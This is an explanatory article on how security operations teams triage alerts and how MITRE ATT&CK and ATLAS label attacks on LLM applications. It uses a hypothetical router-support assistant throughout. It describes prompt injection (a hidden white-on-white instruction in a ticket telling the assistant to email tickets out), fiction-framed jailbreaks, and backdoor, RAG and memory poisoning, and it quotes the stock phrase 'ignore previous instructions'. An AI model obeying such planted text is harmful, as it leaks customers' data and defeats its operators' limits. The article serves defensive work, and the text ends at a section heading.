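# Attacks on AI systems in MITRE's threat frameworks, and how security teams triage the alerts

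## Security operations, threat frameworks and the main attacks on AI systems

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks, investigates anything suspicious and starts the response. A SOC usually has two to ten people (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*). The team works from alerts, which are records that a detection rule or classifier has fired, with some evidence and a severity rating. Triage means deciding whether an alert is real, how much it matters, and whether to close it, watch it or pass it on.

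Many organisations now run applications built on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, and attacks on those applications produce alerts too. Security operations centres (SOCs) describe attacks in a shared vocabulary, most often MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. A companion catalogue, MITRE ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems. The shared vocabulary and triage practices both developed around ordinary computer attacks, so they are easiest to learn from an ordinary attack.

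### From a login to a closed alert

Suppose an employee's account signs in at three in the morning from a country where she has never worked. Her company uses Microsoft Entra ID, a service that checks logins to company accounts and records the time, application, device, location and internet address of each one. At this point the login is only an event. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. It defines an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or systems, or that breaks the law or security policy.

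Entra scores the login as low, medium or high risk. Microsoft defines these levels as its confidence that an unauthorised party knows the user's credentials.

A detection rule then picks the login out of the logs. One such rule is Elastic's *Entra ID Protection* (2025), written for the company's security software. It searches the last nine minutes of Entra's records for risk detections tied to a sign-in, skipping any that someone has already remediated, dismissed or confirmed as safe. The rule's default severity is "high", but Elastic uses Entra's own rating of low, medium or high where there is one. A "high" on this alert therefore indicates confidence that somebody else has the password, but does not show whether an intruder got in or what they did.

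The alert goes into a queue in the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from across the network and applies rules to them. The Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies warn in *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) that a SIEM needs constant tuning. Rules that are too loose trigger so many false alarms that analysts miss real attacks, while overly strict ones trigger no alerts, and the team may then assume the network is safe.

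Many companies also run an XDR (extended detection and response) product, which links alerts from different kinds of system. Microsoft's *Manage incidents* describes how Defender XDR groups related alerts from devices, users and mailboxes into one case. If the employee's laptop raises a malware alert an hour after the strange login, the analyst can see both together. Microsoft calls this case an "incident", a looser use of the word than Nelson and colleagues', since nobody has yet confirmed any harm. The case takes the highest severity among its alerts, though an analyst can change the severity.

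Severity is a rating on the alert, while priority is the order in which the team handles its work. Nelson and colleagues advise teams to rank incidents by scope, likely impact, urgency and the people available, rather than handle them first come, first served. A medium alert on the account of an administrator who can reset everyone's password may well deserve attention before a high one on a trainee's account.

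When an analyst opens the alert, she compares the login with the user's past behaviour. Microsoft's *How To*, a guide to investigating risky logins, lists the properties to check: application, device, location, internet address and browser. The analyst checks whether the device is registered with the company, whether the user is travelling, and whether the address belongs to the company's VPN, which routes staff traffic through another location. She may also ask the user whether they recognise the login, but the guide warns that an intruder may control the user's email or chat account as well.

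If the login looks hostile, the next step is containment, which means keeping the damage from spreading. The analyst can reset the password, which ends the user's current sessions, or block the account. Some companies automate such steps with SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software, but this can lock out legitimate users if the software misclassifies normal behaviour. Analysts can contain a suspected attack before they are certain it is one, and according to Microsoft's guide, more investigation may follow.

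An analyst who cannot settle a case escalates it, which in most SOCs means handing it to a more experienced analyst. Nelson and colleagues define escalation more broadly, as increasing the resources or time for a response, and use "elevation" for bringing in higher management. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the SOC of a US supercomputing centre and found that 65% of successful attacks took more than one analyst to investigate. The investigation after an attack lasted 53 days on average.

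Analysts can close an alert correctly without understanding it. Moosmann and colleagues showed 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases drawn from that SOC's own alarms. The analysts correctly distinguished true from false alarms 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. In one case, the company's own scheduled vulnerability scan had triggered 15 alerts about suspicious network scanning. Looking up the machine in the asset database makes the case trivial, but without that step the alerts look worrying. Twelve analysts at one SOC cannot represent the profession, but the gap is wide, and an analyst who is right for the wrong reason may misjudge the next alert that looks similar.

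### What the framework label adds

Elastic's rule also attaches ATT&CK labels to the alert. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the terms using an attack on Windows passwords. A tactic is the attacker's reason for acting, in this case to get logins, which ATT&CK calls "credential access". A technique is how the attacker pursues that goal, such as dumping stored credentials from a machine. A sub-technique is more specific, such as dumping them from the Local Security Authority secrets, a protected store in Windows. A procedure is a particular implementation, such as using PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into the process that handles logins and then scrape passwords from its memory. One procedure can involve several techniques. Practitioners abbreviate tactics, techniques and procedures as TTPs.

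Elastic files its rule for the suspicious login under three tactics: initial access, credential access, and command and control (an attacker's communication with machines he already controls). The rule covers many kinds of risky sign-in, and the labels list the tactics that such a sign-in might be part of. An analyst who sees "command and control" on the alert does not yet have evidence that an attacker controls any machine.

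Labels have other uses. A SOC can use them to route alerts, so that credential-access alerts go to the people who manage accounts. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATT&CK*, an entry in a training company's glossary, describes two further uses, finding gaps in coverage and hunting. To find gaps, a team can make a coverage map by marking each technique in the ATT&CK table for which it has a detection rule. The map is a useful inventory, but a mark only means that a rule exists. At the supercomputing centre, network alerts could not have detected four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues matched against the alert data. Hunting means searching the logs for signs of a technique without waiting for an alert, which helps against intruders who use a system's own legitimate tools and so set off few alerts. Labels also make reports comparable. Nelson and colleagues recommend sharing observed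 TTPs with other organisations in the same sector, because the same attack often hits several of them.

Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that attacks on AI systems include techniques outside the existing categories. They treat ATLAS as the counterpart of ATT&CK for describing these attacks.

### The parts of an AI application

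A hypothetical company sells internet routers and runs a support assistant built on an LLM. Customers chat with it on the company's website. Support staff use it to sort and answer tickets, which are customers' written requests. The assistant can search the company's help articles and send email.

The model at the centre only takes in text and produces text. Everything else is ordinary software. When a member of staff types "Answer the new ticket about refunds", that request is the user prompt. The software places it after the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company's developers to be polite, never reveal one customer's data to another, and refund nothing above a certain sum. The software then searches the help articles for relevant passages and adds those, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It may also add notes from the assistant's memory,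 a store of facts saved from earlier conversations, such as "this customer prefers email".

The assistant can act because its developers have given it tools, which are functions the model can request by producing text in a set format. When the model requests the ticket, the software fetches it and adds its text to the model's existing input. The model then drafts a reply and requests the email tool, and the software sends the message. An AI system that works through several steps like this is called an agent.

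A prompt classifier is a separate model or filter that scores inputs or outputs for signs of attack. It may block what it flags or only raise an alert, depending on how the company has set it up. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists such filters among the defences outside the model, along with efforts to separate trusted from untrusted data in the prompt.

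That separation is hard because the model receives the developers' instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's ticket as one sequence of text. Developers can mark where each part came from and train the model to treat it accordingly, but nothing in the design guarantees that it will. Correctly written software prevents a database from running a customer's surname as a command, whereas LLMs have no equally firm barrier.

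### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoning

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. For example, a customer might tell the support assistant that they are writing a novel together and that the hero must now explain how to break into a neighbour's router, in enough detail to work. If the assistant complies, the jailbreak has succeeded, even though no data has leaked and the assistant has sent no email.

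Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it, as when a customer writes that the refund limit no longer applies and that the assistant should approve the full amount. It is indirect if it arrives in something the assistant reads. For example, an attacker could file a ticket about a broken router and add a line, in white letters on a white background, telling the assistant to email the ten latest tickets to an outside address. When a member of staff then asks the assistant for a summary of the day's tickets, her request triggers the attack. Her name may appear on the alert, even though she did nothing wrong and could not see the line.

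Kiribuchi and colleagues note that "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" often refer to the same attack. They prefer "prompt injection" because it describes the mechanism, while "jailbreak" describes the result, a bypassed safeguard. One message can be both, but the distinction is still useful in a SOC because it changes where the analyst looks for damage. The analyst reads the model's answer after a jailbreak, but after an injection must also check which tools the assistant used and whose data it accessed.

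Poisoning corrupts what a model learns from or looks up. In the support assistant it can happen in three places.

The first is the training data. Suppose the company retrains its model every few months on past tickets. An attacker could file many tickets that pair an odd phrase with an approved refund, so that the retrained model approves refunds whenever the phrase appears. Kiribuchi and colleagues call this backdoor poisoning. The model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. They distinguish it from targeted poisoning, which changes the model's behaviour on particular inputs, and untargeted poisoning, which lowers its overall accuracy.

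The document store is easier to reach. Anyone who can edit a help article can plant a false bank account number in it, and the assistant will give that number to every customer who asks how to pay. If the article also contains instructions for the assistant, the poisoning delivers an indirect prompt injection too. The categories overlap here, and Kiribuchi and colleagues place ATLAS's entry for RAG poisoning under prompt injection.

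Finally, an attacker can poison the agent's memory. A hostile ticket might lead the assistant to save an instruction to copy all billing questions to a certain address. Deleting the ticket does not delete the saved instruction, so the assistant may follow it weeks later in a conversation with someone else.

### Four outcomes of triage

Security staff use "false positive" loosely. Moosmann and colleagues, for example, list a company's own vulnerability scan as a false positive, although the rule correctly detected a scan. Yang and colleagues use four more precise categories, which also suit AI alerts.

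| Outcome | Suspicious login | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| False positive: the rule mistook harmless activity for an attack | The employee signed in from home, and the location data was wrong | A customer complains that her router "ignores all instructions", and the classifier fires |
| Real but harmless: the rule matched correctly, and there is a legitimate reason | A hired tester signs in during an authorised test | The company's own testers send known jailbreaks |
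| Attack that failed | A stranger has the password but cannot pass the second login check | A ticket contains a planted instruction, and the assistant does not act on it |
| Attack that worked | The stranger gets in and reads her mail | The assistant emails other customers' tickets to the attacker |

A real attack that failed is not a false positive. The rule was right, and the attacker may try again.

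The middle two rows account for most of the alerts, at least at the supercomputing centre. Its network monitoring produced 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, for a team of nine. Yang and colleagues classed 49% as real activity with a legitimate explanation and at least 27% as failed attacks. About 0.01% related to successful attacks. The centre keeps parts of its network open to outside researchers, so a bank's figures would differ. The findings broadly match *99% False Positives*, in which practitioners told Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic that most of what they call false positives are true alarms with a legitimate explanation.

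If an analyst marks the tester's login as "safe" in Entra, the system stops treating similar logins as risky. That would be a mistake after a simulated attack, so Microsoft's guide advises choosing "dismiss" instead, which lets similar logins still raise alerts. Microsoft's *Manage incidents* lists three classifications for a finished case in Defender: true positive, expected activity and false positive. Failed and successful attacks both count as true positives, so the classification alone doesn't show whether an attack succeeded.

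In an ordinary intrusion, later traces usually show whether an attack succeeded. A login record itself shows whether the sign-in worked. In November 2021 an attacker tried several of the supercomputing centre's servers without success, then got into one through a misconfigured database and downloaded three files to it within two minutes. Nearly all of the alerts that Yang and colleagues tie to the case came from the compromised server's later activity, including 1,069 attempts to log in to other machines.

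An alert from a prompt classifier often comes with no such trace. A high score means that the text resembles an attack. For the ticket with the white lettering, the classifier may have blocked the text before the model saw it, the model may have read the line and carried on with its summary, or the model may have sent the ten tickets. All three can produce the same alert, and if the alert holds only the suspicious text, the analyst cannot tell which happened. She needs the assistant's reply, the record of its tool requests and the mail server's log, and the company may not have kept all of them.

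Sending the same text to the assistant again does not reliably show whether the original attack succeeded, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. With a jailbreak, analysts may disagree about whether it worked even when they have the full reply. For example, an assistant that refuses to explain how to break into a house but names the tool a burglar would use has partly complied. If the hostile text reached the assistant's memory, an attack that seems to have failed may still succeed in a later conversation.

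## How MITRE's frameworks classify attacks on AI systems

An alert about the ticket with the white lettering may reach the analyst labeled AML.T0051, the ATLAS identifier for LLM prompt injection. To interpret the label, she needs to know which version of ATLAS it comes from and what that version's entry contains. Both ATLAS and ATT&CK changed a good deal during 2026.

### From a 2020 matrix to monthly releases

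ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of attacks on machine learning that MITRE published with Microsoft and other organisations. MITRE launched it as ATLAS in June 2021. Many of the early entries apply to what ATLAS now calls predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or score things, such as malware detectors. In one of these attacks, someone alters an image slightly so that the model mislabels it, while a person still recognises the object.

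The creation dates in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the framework's data file for July 2026, show that its coverage has widened. Entries for prompt injection and jailbreaks date from October 2023, and entries for poisoned document stores from March 2025. At the end of September 2025, MITRE added entries on agents that it had developed with the AI security company Zenity. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), that release of the framework contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. In October 2025, MITRE added a sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, which covers attackers who move from one part of an AI environment to another. Additions in 2026 include entries on agents that attackers launch inside a victim's network and on tools that attackers have tampered with.

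Much of this growth came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started with its member companies in 2024. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. It also helped produce a first rapid-response report, on the open-source agent OpenClaw. Sixteen organisations contributed, among them Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens. Such companies see attacks early, but some also sell products that detect them, so they have a commercial interest in what the catalogue covers.

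ATLAS now has a new release every month, which keeps its entries current but makes old labels harder to interpret. For instance, AML.T0053 began as "LLM Plugin Compromise" and is now "AI Agent Tool Invocation", and its description has expanded to cover agents opening other applications through links. If a case file records only "AML.T0053", a later reader has to guess which description the analyst used, so the ATLAS version number belongs next to the label.

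### What an ATLAS entry contains

Indirect prompt injection has the identifier AML.T0051.001. "AML" marks it as an ATLAS entry, "T0051" is the technique and ".001" is the sub-technique. Tactics have identifiers beginning with "AML.TA". The "AML" prefix is easy to drop when copying a label into another system, which can change the label's meaning. For example, AML.TA0005 is Execution in ATLAS, while TA0005 is now Stealth in ATT&CK.

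An entry can belong to more than one tactic, because attackers use the same technique for different purposes. It may also have an ATT&CK reference, which points to the entry in the older catalogue that MITRE adapted. Phishing in ATLAS (AML.T0052) points to Phishing in ATT&CK (T1566). The entries for prompt injection, jailbreaks and context poisoning have no such reference.

An ATLAS entry that references an ATT&CK entry is not necessarily equivalent to it. ATLAS's Drive-by Compromise, for example, covers AI agents that read a hostile web page on a user's behalf, as well as users who visit one. Some of the references are also wrong or out of date. Exploitation for Credential Access (AML.T0106) points to T1211, which MITRE's *Exploitation for Defense Evasion* describes as a way to bypass security software. ATLAS's entry for impersonation still points to T1656, although MITRE made impersonation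 a sub-technique of a new entry, Social Engineering (T1684), in April 2026, according to the security company Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026). Software that uses these references to convert ATLAS labels into ATT&CK labels will repeat both errors without anyone noticing.

The platform field shows which systems a technique applies to: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or "enterprise", which means ordinary company IT. Prompt injection applies to generative and agentic AI. The field is useful for filtering, but some of its values are doubtful too. For example, MITRE lists the theft of a login session for an AI application under predictive AI alone, although the description is about chat histories and agents' control panels.

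Many of the enterprise entries are ordinary intrusion techniques, such as stealing passwords, that also matter to AI systems. Others describe attackers who use AI against people or ordinary computers. Examples are Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001) and Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102), in which malware uses a language model to write its commands. An ATLAS label on an alert therefore doesn't prove that anyone has attacked an AI system.

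The remaining field, maturity, grades the evidence that a technique works. MITRE introduced it in September 2025 with three values:

- Feasible: researchers have made the technique work in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: testers have made it work against a realistic AI system, for example in an authorised attack exercise.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

MITRE rates direct prompt injection and exfiltration through an agent's tools as realized, but rates indirect prompt injection and the poisoning of an agent's memory only as demonstrated. Cunningham and Dotter present the rating as a way to separate emerging threats from mature ones. A team with time to write only five new detection rules could reasonably begin with the realized techniques.

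The ratings need checking against the technique descriptions. Deepfake-assisted phishing is rated "feasible", the lowest grade, but its description cites a series of real frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The ratings also don't help with triage, because they summarise what is publicly known about a technique in general, and an alert on a "feasible" technique may be the first real case. Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046), also rated "feasible", targets triage itself. The attacker floods an AI system with junk so that analysts waste time on the resulting detections.

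### Two tactics without an ATT&CK counterpart

Fourteen of the 16 ATLAS tactics refer to an ATT&CK tactic. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, cover activity with no close equivalent in an ordinary intrusion.

AI Model Access is about how much of the model the attacker can reach. This ranges from having a full copy, including its parameters (the numbers the model learned in training), to just using a product that has a model inside it, as any customer of the router company does when opening the chat window. The attacker may also have no digital access and influence the model through the physical world, by changing what is in front of its camera.

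In ATT&CK, access usually means entering a system without authorization, while in ATLAS it often means using a public service normally. A customer who opens a support chat has gained what ATLAS calls AI model access without doing anything wrong, so a SOC could hardly raise an alert on it.

AI Attack Staging covers preparation that an attacker tailors to a particular model. The attacker can train a substitute model that behaves like the target, find inputs that fool the substitute, and then use those inputs on the target. The tactic also includes poisoning the target model. The closest tactic in ATT&CK is Resource Development, which covers buying servers or creating accounts and is also in ATLAS.

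MITRE notes that attackers can do some of their staging offline, and that testing an attack in advance may take few or no queries to the real system. The SOC may therefore never see, in the company's logs, the failed attempts that often warn of an ordinary break-in. The first hostile message the support assistant receives may be one the attacker already knows works on the same model elsewhere.

### The entries for jailbreaks, injection and poisoning

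Six entries cover most of the attacks on the support assistant. The tactics in the table come from ATLAS's late 2025 matrix, and the July 2026 descriptions are broadly consistent with them.

| Entry | Identifier | Tactic | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection | AML.T0051 | Execution | A ticket tells the assistant to email other tickets to an outsider |
| LLM Jailbreak | AML.T0054 | Defense Evasion, Privilege Escalation | A customer uses a story to get instructions for breaking into a router |
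| Poison Training Data | AML.T0020 | Resource Development, Persistence | Fake tickets teach the next model to approve refunds |
| False RAG Entry Injection | AML.T0071 | Defense Evasion | A help article contains text that imitates a separate article |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | AML.T0080 | Persistence | A ticket leads the assistant to save a hostile instruction |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | AML.T0086 | Exfiltration | The assistant sends customers' tickets out by email |

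MITRE lists prompt injection under Execution, a tactic it describes as running malicious code. This is odd because the line in the ticket is plain English, but it makes sense if one thinks of the model as the machine that carries out the instruction. The entry also describes prompt injection as a possible route of initial access, so MITRE's text also supports an analyst who chooses that tactic instead.

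The entry has three sub-techniques. Two are direct and indirect injection, which are already described. MITRE added the third, Triggered (AML.T0051.002), in November 2025. It covers hostile text that takes effect when a user does something or an event occurs in the victim's systems, and it applies only to agents.

The jailbreak entry is broader than the everyday meaning of the word. It includes changing a model's parameters or removing its safety mechanisms to produce an "uncensored" version. If a company runs a downloadable model on its own servers, someone with access to those servers could jailbreak the model this way without sending it a prompt, and a prompt classifier would not detect it.

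MITRE assigns a jailbreak to a tactic based on the attacker's goal. Getting the model to reveal information or write harmful text counts as Defense Evasion, while getting it to use tools for the attacker's own purposes counts as Privilege Escalation. The same prompt could serve either goal, so an analyst responding to an alert generally has to guess the attacker's goal from the prompt.

A training-data poisoning attack can need two labels, for steps that happen months apart. In the refund example, the attacker files the fake tickets before the company retrains its model, which ATLAS classifies as Poison Training Data. Later, somebody types the odd phrase that sets off the refund. ATLAS classifies that step as Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) but lists it only under predictive AI, so a team that runs only language models and filters out predictive AI entries will not see it. Another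 entry, Erode Dataset Integrity (AML.T0059), covers attackers who only want to make the data less useful.

False RAG Entry Injection covers only attacks in which one document contains a second, fake document with its own title, author and date. When the software retrieves the real document, the model treats the fake part as a separate search result. The fake has no record of its own in the document store, so monitoring tools miss it, nobody can delete it directly, and an analyst who searches the store for the article the assistant quoted won't find an entry for it.

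The false bank account number in the help article belongs under the wider entry, RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070), rather than the narrower one just described, because the attacker only changed the contents of a real article. Payment details are a realistic target. Zenity Labs, the research arm of the company that worked on the agent entries, describes an ATLAS case study in which an outsider manipulates Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, without needing a stolen account. When an employee asks for a supplier's bank details, the assistant gives a fraudulent answer.

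Context poisoning has two sub-techniques, which differ in how long the effect lasts. Poisoned memory carries over into later conversations. A poisoned thread affects only the conversation that contains the hostile text, but that conversation can last a long time and have many participants. MITRE gives the example of an agent in a shared Slack channel, where one message can change how the agent answers everyone else.

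The exfiltration entry covers any tool that can write data somewhere an attacker can read it, including tools that send emails, edit documents or update customer records. The attack does not require a prompt injection, because the tool itself may be malicious. For example, an email tool may send the right message to the right person but add a hidden recipient. In that case the prompts, the model's reasoning and its tool request may all look normal, and the extra address appears only in the mail server's log.

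### What changed in ATT&CK in 2026

Until April 2026, ATT&CK had a large tactic called Defense Evasion. Version 19, released on 28 April, split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. Stealth means hiding one's actions or making them look like normal behaviour. Defense Impairment means breaking security tools and the systems that feed them data, so that defenders can no longer see or trust what is happening. In MITRE's current list of tactics, Stealth keeps Defense Evasion's old identifier, TA0005, and Defense Impairment has a new one, TA0112.

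The distinction matters to a SOC because a better search of the logs may still find evidence of an attacker who is hiding. If the attacker has switched off logging, the evidence for that period may not exist, so a lack of alerts does little to show that there was no attack.

Version 19 also added several techniques that mention AI, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* describes. Most concern attackers who use AI as a tool, for example to research a target with a public chatbot or to generate the text, voices and images for a fraud. One new technique comes closer to attacks on AI systems. It covers hiding text by writing it in Unicode characters that take up space in a file but do not appear on screen. Prompt injections in emails and documents are included only as an example of what an attacker might hide this way.

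MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October announce "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" for company networks and a new case involving an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The catalogue for company networks grew from 222 to 227 techniques. The additions include prompt injection and the removal of data by AI agents, according to *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), an article for a Japanese security news site.

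Before October, the division between ATLAS and ATT&CK was fairly clean, and an analyst who wanted to label a prompt injection as such needed ATLAS. ATT&CK now covers it too, three years after ATLAS did, so a SOC that uses both has to decide which label to count in its statistics. Otherwise, if one rule is tagged with ATLAS and another with ATT&CK, the same kind of attack will appear in two places.

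### Old labels after the split

Renaming a tactic affects detection rules, dashboards and reports, because they all store its label. Suppose a SOC has 40 rules tagged with Defense Evasion, ten of which detect attempts to switch off security tools. A dashboard that groups rules by tactic identifier will now show 40 rules for Stealth and none for Defense Impairment, which overstates the team's coverage of Stealth and shows a gap in Defense Impairment that doesn't exist. If the dashboard groups rules by tactic name instead, it will still show all 40 under Defense Evasion, a tactic that MITRE has abolished.

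The repair is manageable for ATT&CK's own techniques. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, a guide from a company that sells SOC automation, explains that most techniques kept their identifiers and changed only their tactic. A few moved to other tactics altogether, such as Execution or Lateral Movement. A conversion table lists each move. Some identifiers did change, and Hermes Codex, a security reference site, warns that MITRE merged Impair Defenses (T1562) into Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), so rules that detect tampering with security software need a new label.

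ATLAS is harder to fix. Its July 2026 data, three months after the split, still has a tactic called Defense Evasion whose ATT&CK reference leads to TA0005, which is now Stealth. That match is right for some entries, such as white text on a white background or a prompt in an encoding that a filter cannot read, because both are attempts to hide. It at best partly fits Exploitation for Defense Evasion (AML.T0107), whose description includes disabling security software.

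Jailbreaks fit neither of the new tactics well. The customer who asks for router instructions inside a story may do so openly, every word stays in the log, and he doesn't damage any monitoring. He has persuaded the model to disregard its rules, which the old, vaguer heading could cover. A SOC that converts the label automatically will report its jailbreaks as Stealth, and a manager reading the quarterly figures may wrongly conclude that attackers are hiding from the company's monitoring. Until MITRE revises the tactic, keeping the ATLAS label would be safer than translating it.

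### One ticket in two frameworks

The ticket with the white text shows how the catalogues differ in practice. Suppose the attack succeeds completely, so that when the employee asks for a summary, the assistant emails the ten latest tickets to the attacker.

| What happened | ATT&CK | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker files a ticket through the public form | Initial Access: Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) or Phishing (T1566) | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) |
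| He writes the instruction in white on white | Stealth: nearest match Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) |
| The assistant follows the instruction | The prompt injection technique new in version 20 | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) |
| It fetches the ten tickets | Collection: Data from Information Repositories (T1213) | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0085.001) |
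| It emails them out | The agent exfiltration technique new in version 20, or Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048) | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) |

The ATLAS column fits more closely. MITRE's description of AML.T0093 mentions ticketing systems, and its description of AML.T0068 mentions text in the same colour as the background. However, everybody in the SOC already knows ATT&CK, and the later steps in that column lead to familiar places to look, such as the ticket database and the mail server.

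Careful analysts disagree even about the first row. Exploit Public-Facing Application covers attacks that use a weakness in an internet-facing program. The ticket form accepted and stored the ticket as it should, and the weakness was in the model behind it. Phishing describes the method better, because the attacker sent a deceptive message and waited for someone to act on it. But phishing deceives people, and the employee never saw the message. Either choice is defensible, and depending on which they choose, analysts could send the case to colleagues who fix web applications or to those who handle suspicious email.

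Analysts can also disagree about how to classify this attack in ATLAS. The injection is indirect because the instruction reached the assistant through a ticket. It is also triggered because it took effect when the employee asked for a summary, and ATLAS defines triggered injections by a user's action. MITRE notes that triggered injections may already be in the victim's systems after the attacker has used AML.T0093, as happened here. An analyst might choose "indirect" to describe how the text arrived or "triggered" to describe what activated it.

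The ticket itself can also be labeled AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), which covers hostile content in a data source that an agent reads through a tool, because the assistant reads tickets through a tool. MITRE says that where the content came in through a public application, the activity "may also constitute" AML.T0093, so both labels are correct in that case. If one analyst records both and a colleague records one, their monthly totals will differ although they saw the same attacks.

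The customer's direct injection about the refund limit may also be a jailbreak, depending on what counts as a guardrail. ATLAS defines a jailbreak as getting a model past its safety behaviour or its guardrails. A refund limit has little to do with safety, but the developers added it to restrain the assistant. The descriptions of the two techniques overlap too much to settle the question. MITRE lists "ignore previous instructions" among the common ways to jailbreak a model, and describes prompt injections as often designed to make a model ignore its instructions.

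The labels also depend on the outcome, which an analyst may not know. If the classifier blocked the ticket, AML.T0093 still applies, because its description requires only that the attacker put the prompt into the system intending an AI to read it. AML.T0051 covers prompts that cause a model to act in unintended ways, so on a strict reading it does not apply to a blocked prompt. In practice few people read the entries so strictly, and neither catalogue has a field for whether an attempt succeeded. If the case note records what the ticket contained and which tools the assistant used, somebody can work out the label again from those facts.

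### What the catalogues leave out

MITRE classifies prompt injections mainly by how they arrive. Hostile text that an attacker submits through a company's own application is AML.T0093. If the text is on the attacker's website, it is Drive-by Compromise, and if a tampered tool returns it, it is a form of AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110). Other entries classify injections by the attacker's goal, such as leaking data, extracting the system prompt or making the prompt copy itself into the model's output.

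ATLAS covers how attackers build the text in far less detail. It has entries for prompt obfuscation and for instructions that wait for a later event. The jailbreak entry lists nine common strategies, including role play, fiction, gradual escalation over several messages and unusual output formats, but none has an identifier. PIAtlas, an analysis from October 2026, also found that ATLAS sorts injections mostly by delivery and goal, and hardly by how they are built.

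A coverage map based on ATLAS doesn't show which kinds of wording a filter misses. A classifier that catches "ignore previous instructions" but misses every attack written as a story gets the same mark against AML.T0054 as one that catches both. A team that wants to find these gaps needs a more detailed list than ATLAS provides.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), goes further in this direction. It classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It divides poisoning by its effect on the model, as Kiribuchi and colleagues do. It also separates jailbreaks that attackers write by hand from those they generate by optimisation, and explains why the manual ones work. Some set two of the model's objectives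 against each other, such as being helpful and being safe. Others use a form of input, such as an encoding, that the safety training did not cover.

The NIST taxonomy is the better guide for a researcher designing a test. It is less useful to an analyst following an intrusion, because it concentrates on the attack against the model and has little on how the attacker found the company's ticket form, stole a password or moved to the next machine. ATLAS connects those steps and illustrates them with cases. The two also group attacks differently. The NIST taxonomy includes jailbreaks under direct prompting attacks and treats indirect prompt injection separately. ATLAS treats direct and indirect injection as variants of one technique and the jailbreak as another technique. Statistics based on the two schemes therefore cannot simply be added together.

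Both ATLAS and ATT&CK also assume an attacker. If the support assistant misreads a harmless request and emails ten tickets to the wrong customer, the mail log looks much as it would after an attack, and the leak is just as bad for the customers whose data it exposed. But the exfiltration entry doesn't apply, because it requires an adversary. An analyst who starts from the exfiltration label may spend hours looking for an attacker.

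MITRE can take a long time to add a new attack to ATLAS. The security company Invariant Labs warned in April 2025 that attackers could hide instructions in the descriptions of an agent's tools. ATLAS's entry for this method, known as tool poisoning, dates from 30 March 2026, nearly a year later. MITRE can also be much quicker. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that a piece of malware was receiving commands through OpenAI's API, and ATLAS had an entry for that method by 24 December.

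Defenders of the frameworks can reply that the delay is by design. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". If it included every attack from every research paper, it would be enormous, and SOCs would write rules for things that no attacker has ever done. Analysts already have enough to do, as the supercomputing centre's 115 million alerts suggest. On this view, ATT&CK was right to wait until 2026 to include prompt injection.

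That is a good defence of ATT&CK, but it only partly covers ATLAS, because MITRE accepts techniques into ATLAS that have worked only in research and created the "feasible" grade for them. Waiting for a real attack therefore cannot explain why a published, working technique is missing. More likely reasons are that too few people are available to write entries and that researchers find new attacks quickly. Monthly releases should help with the first. In the meantime, an alert that matches no entry may still be an attack, and analysts should not close it just because there is no match.

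## What AI security products alert on and how they rate severity

Analysts usually see MITRE's labels in a security product. The product's vendor decides which activity raises an alert, which tactics to label it with and how severe to rate it. Several vendors publish lists of these choices. The lists show what each vendor set out to detect, but controlled tests are needed to measure how often the detection works. Microsoft Defender for Cloud, which monitors systems that companies run on Microsoft's Azure cloud, has one of the more detailed lists of AI alerts.

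### From a jailbreak to an incident

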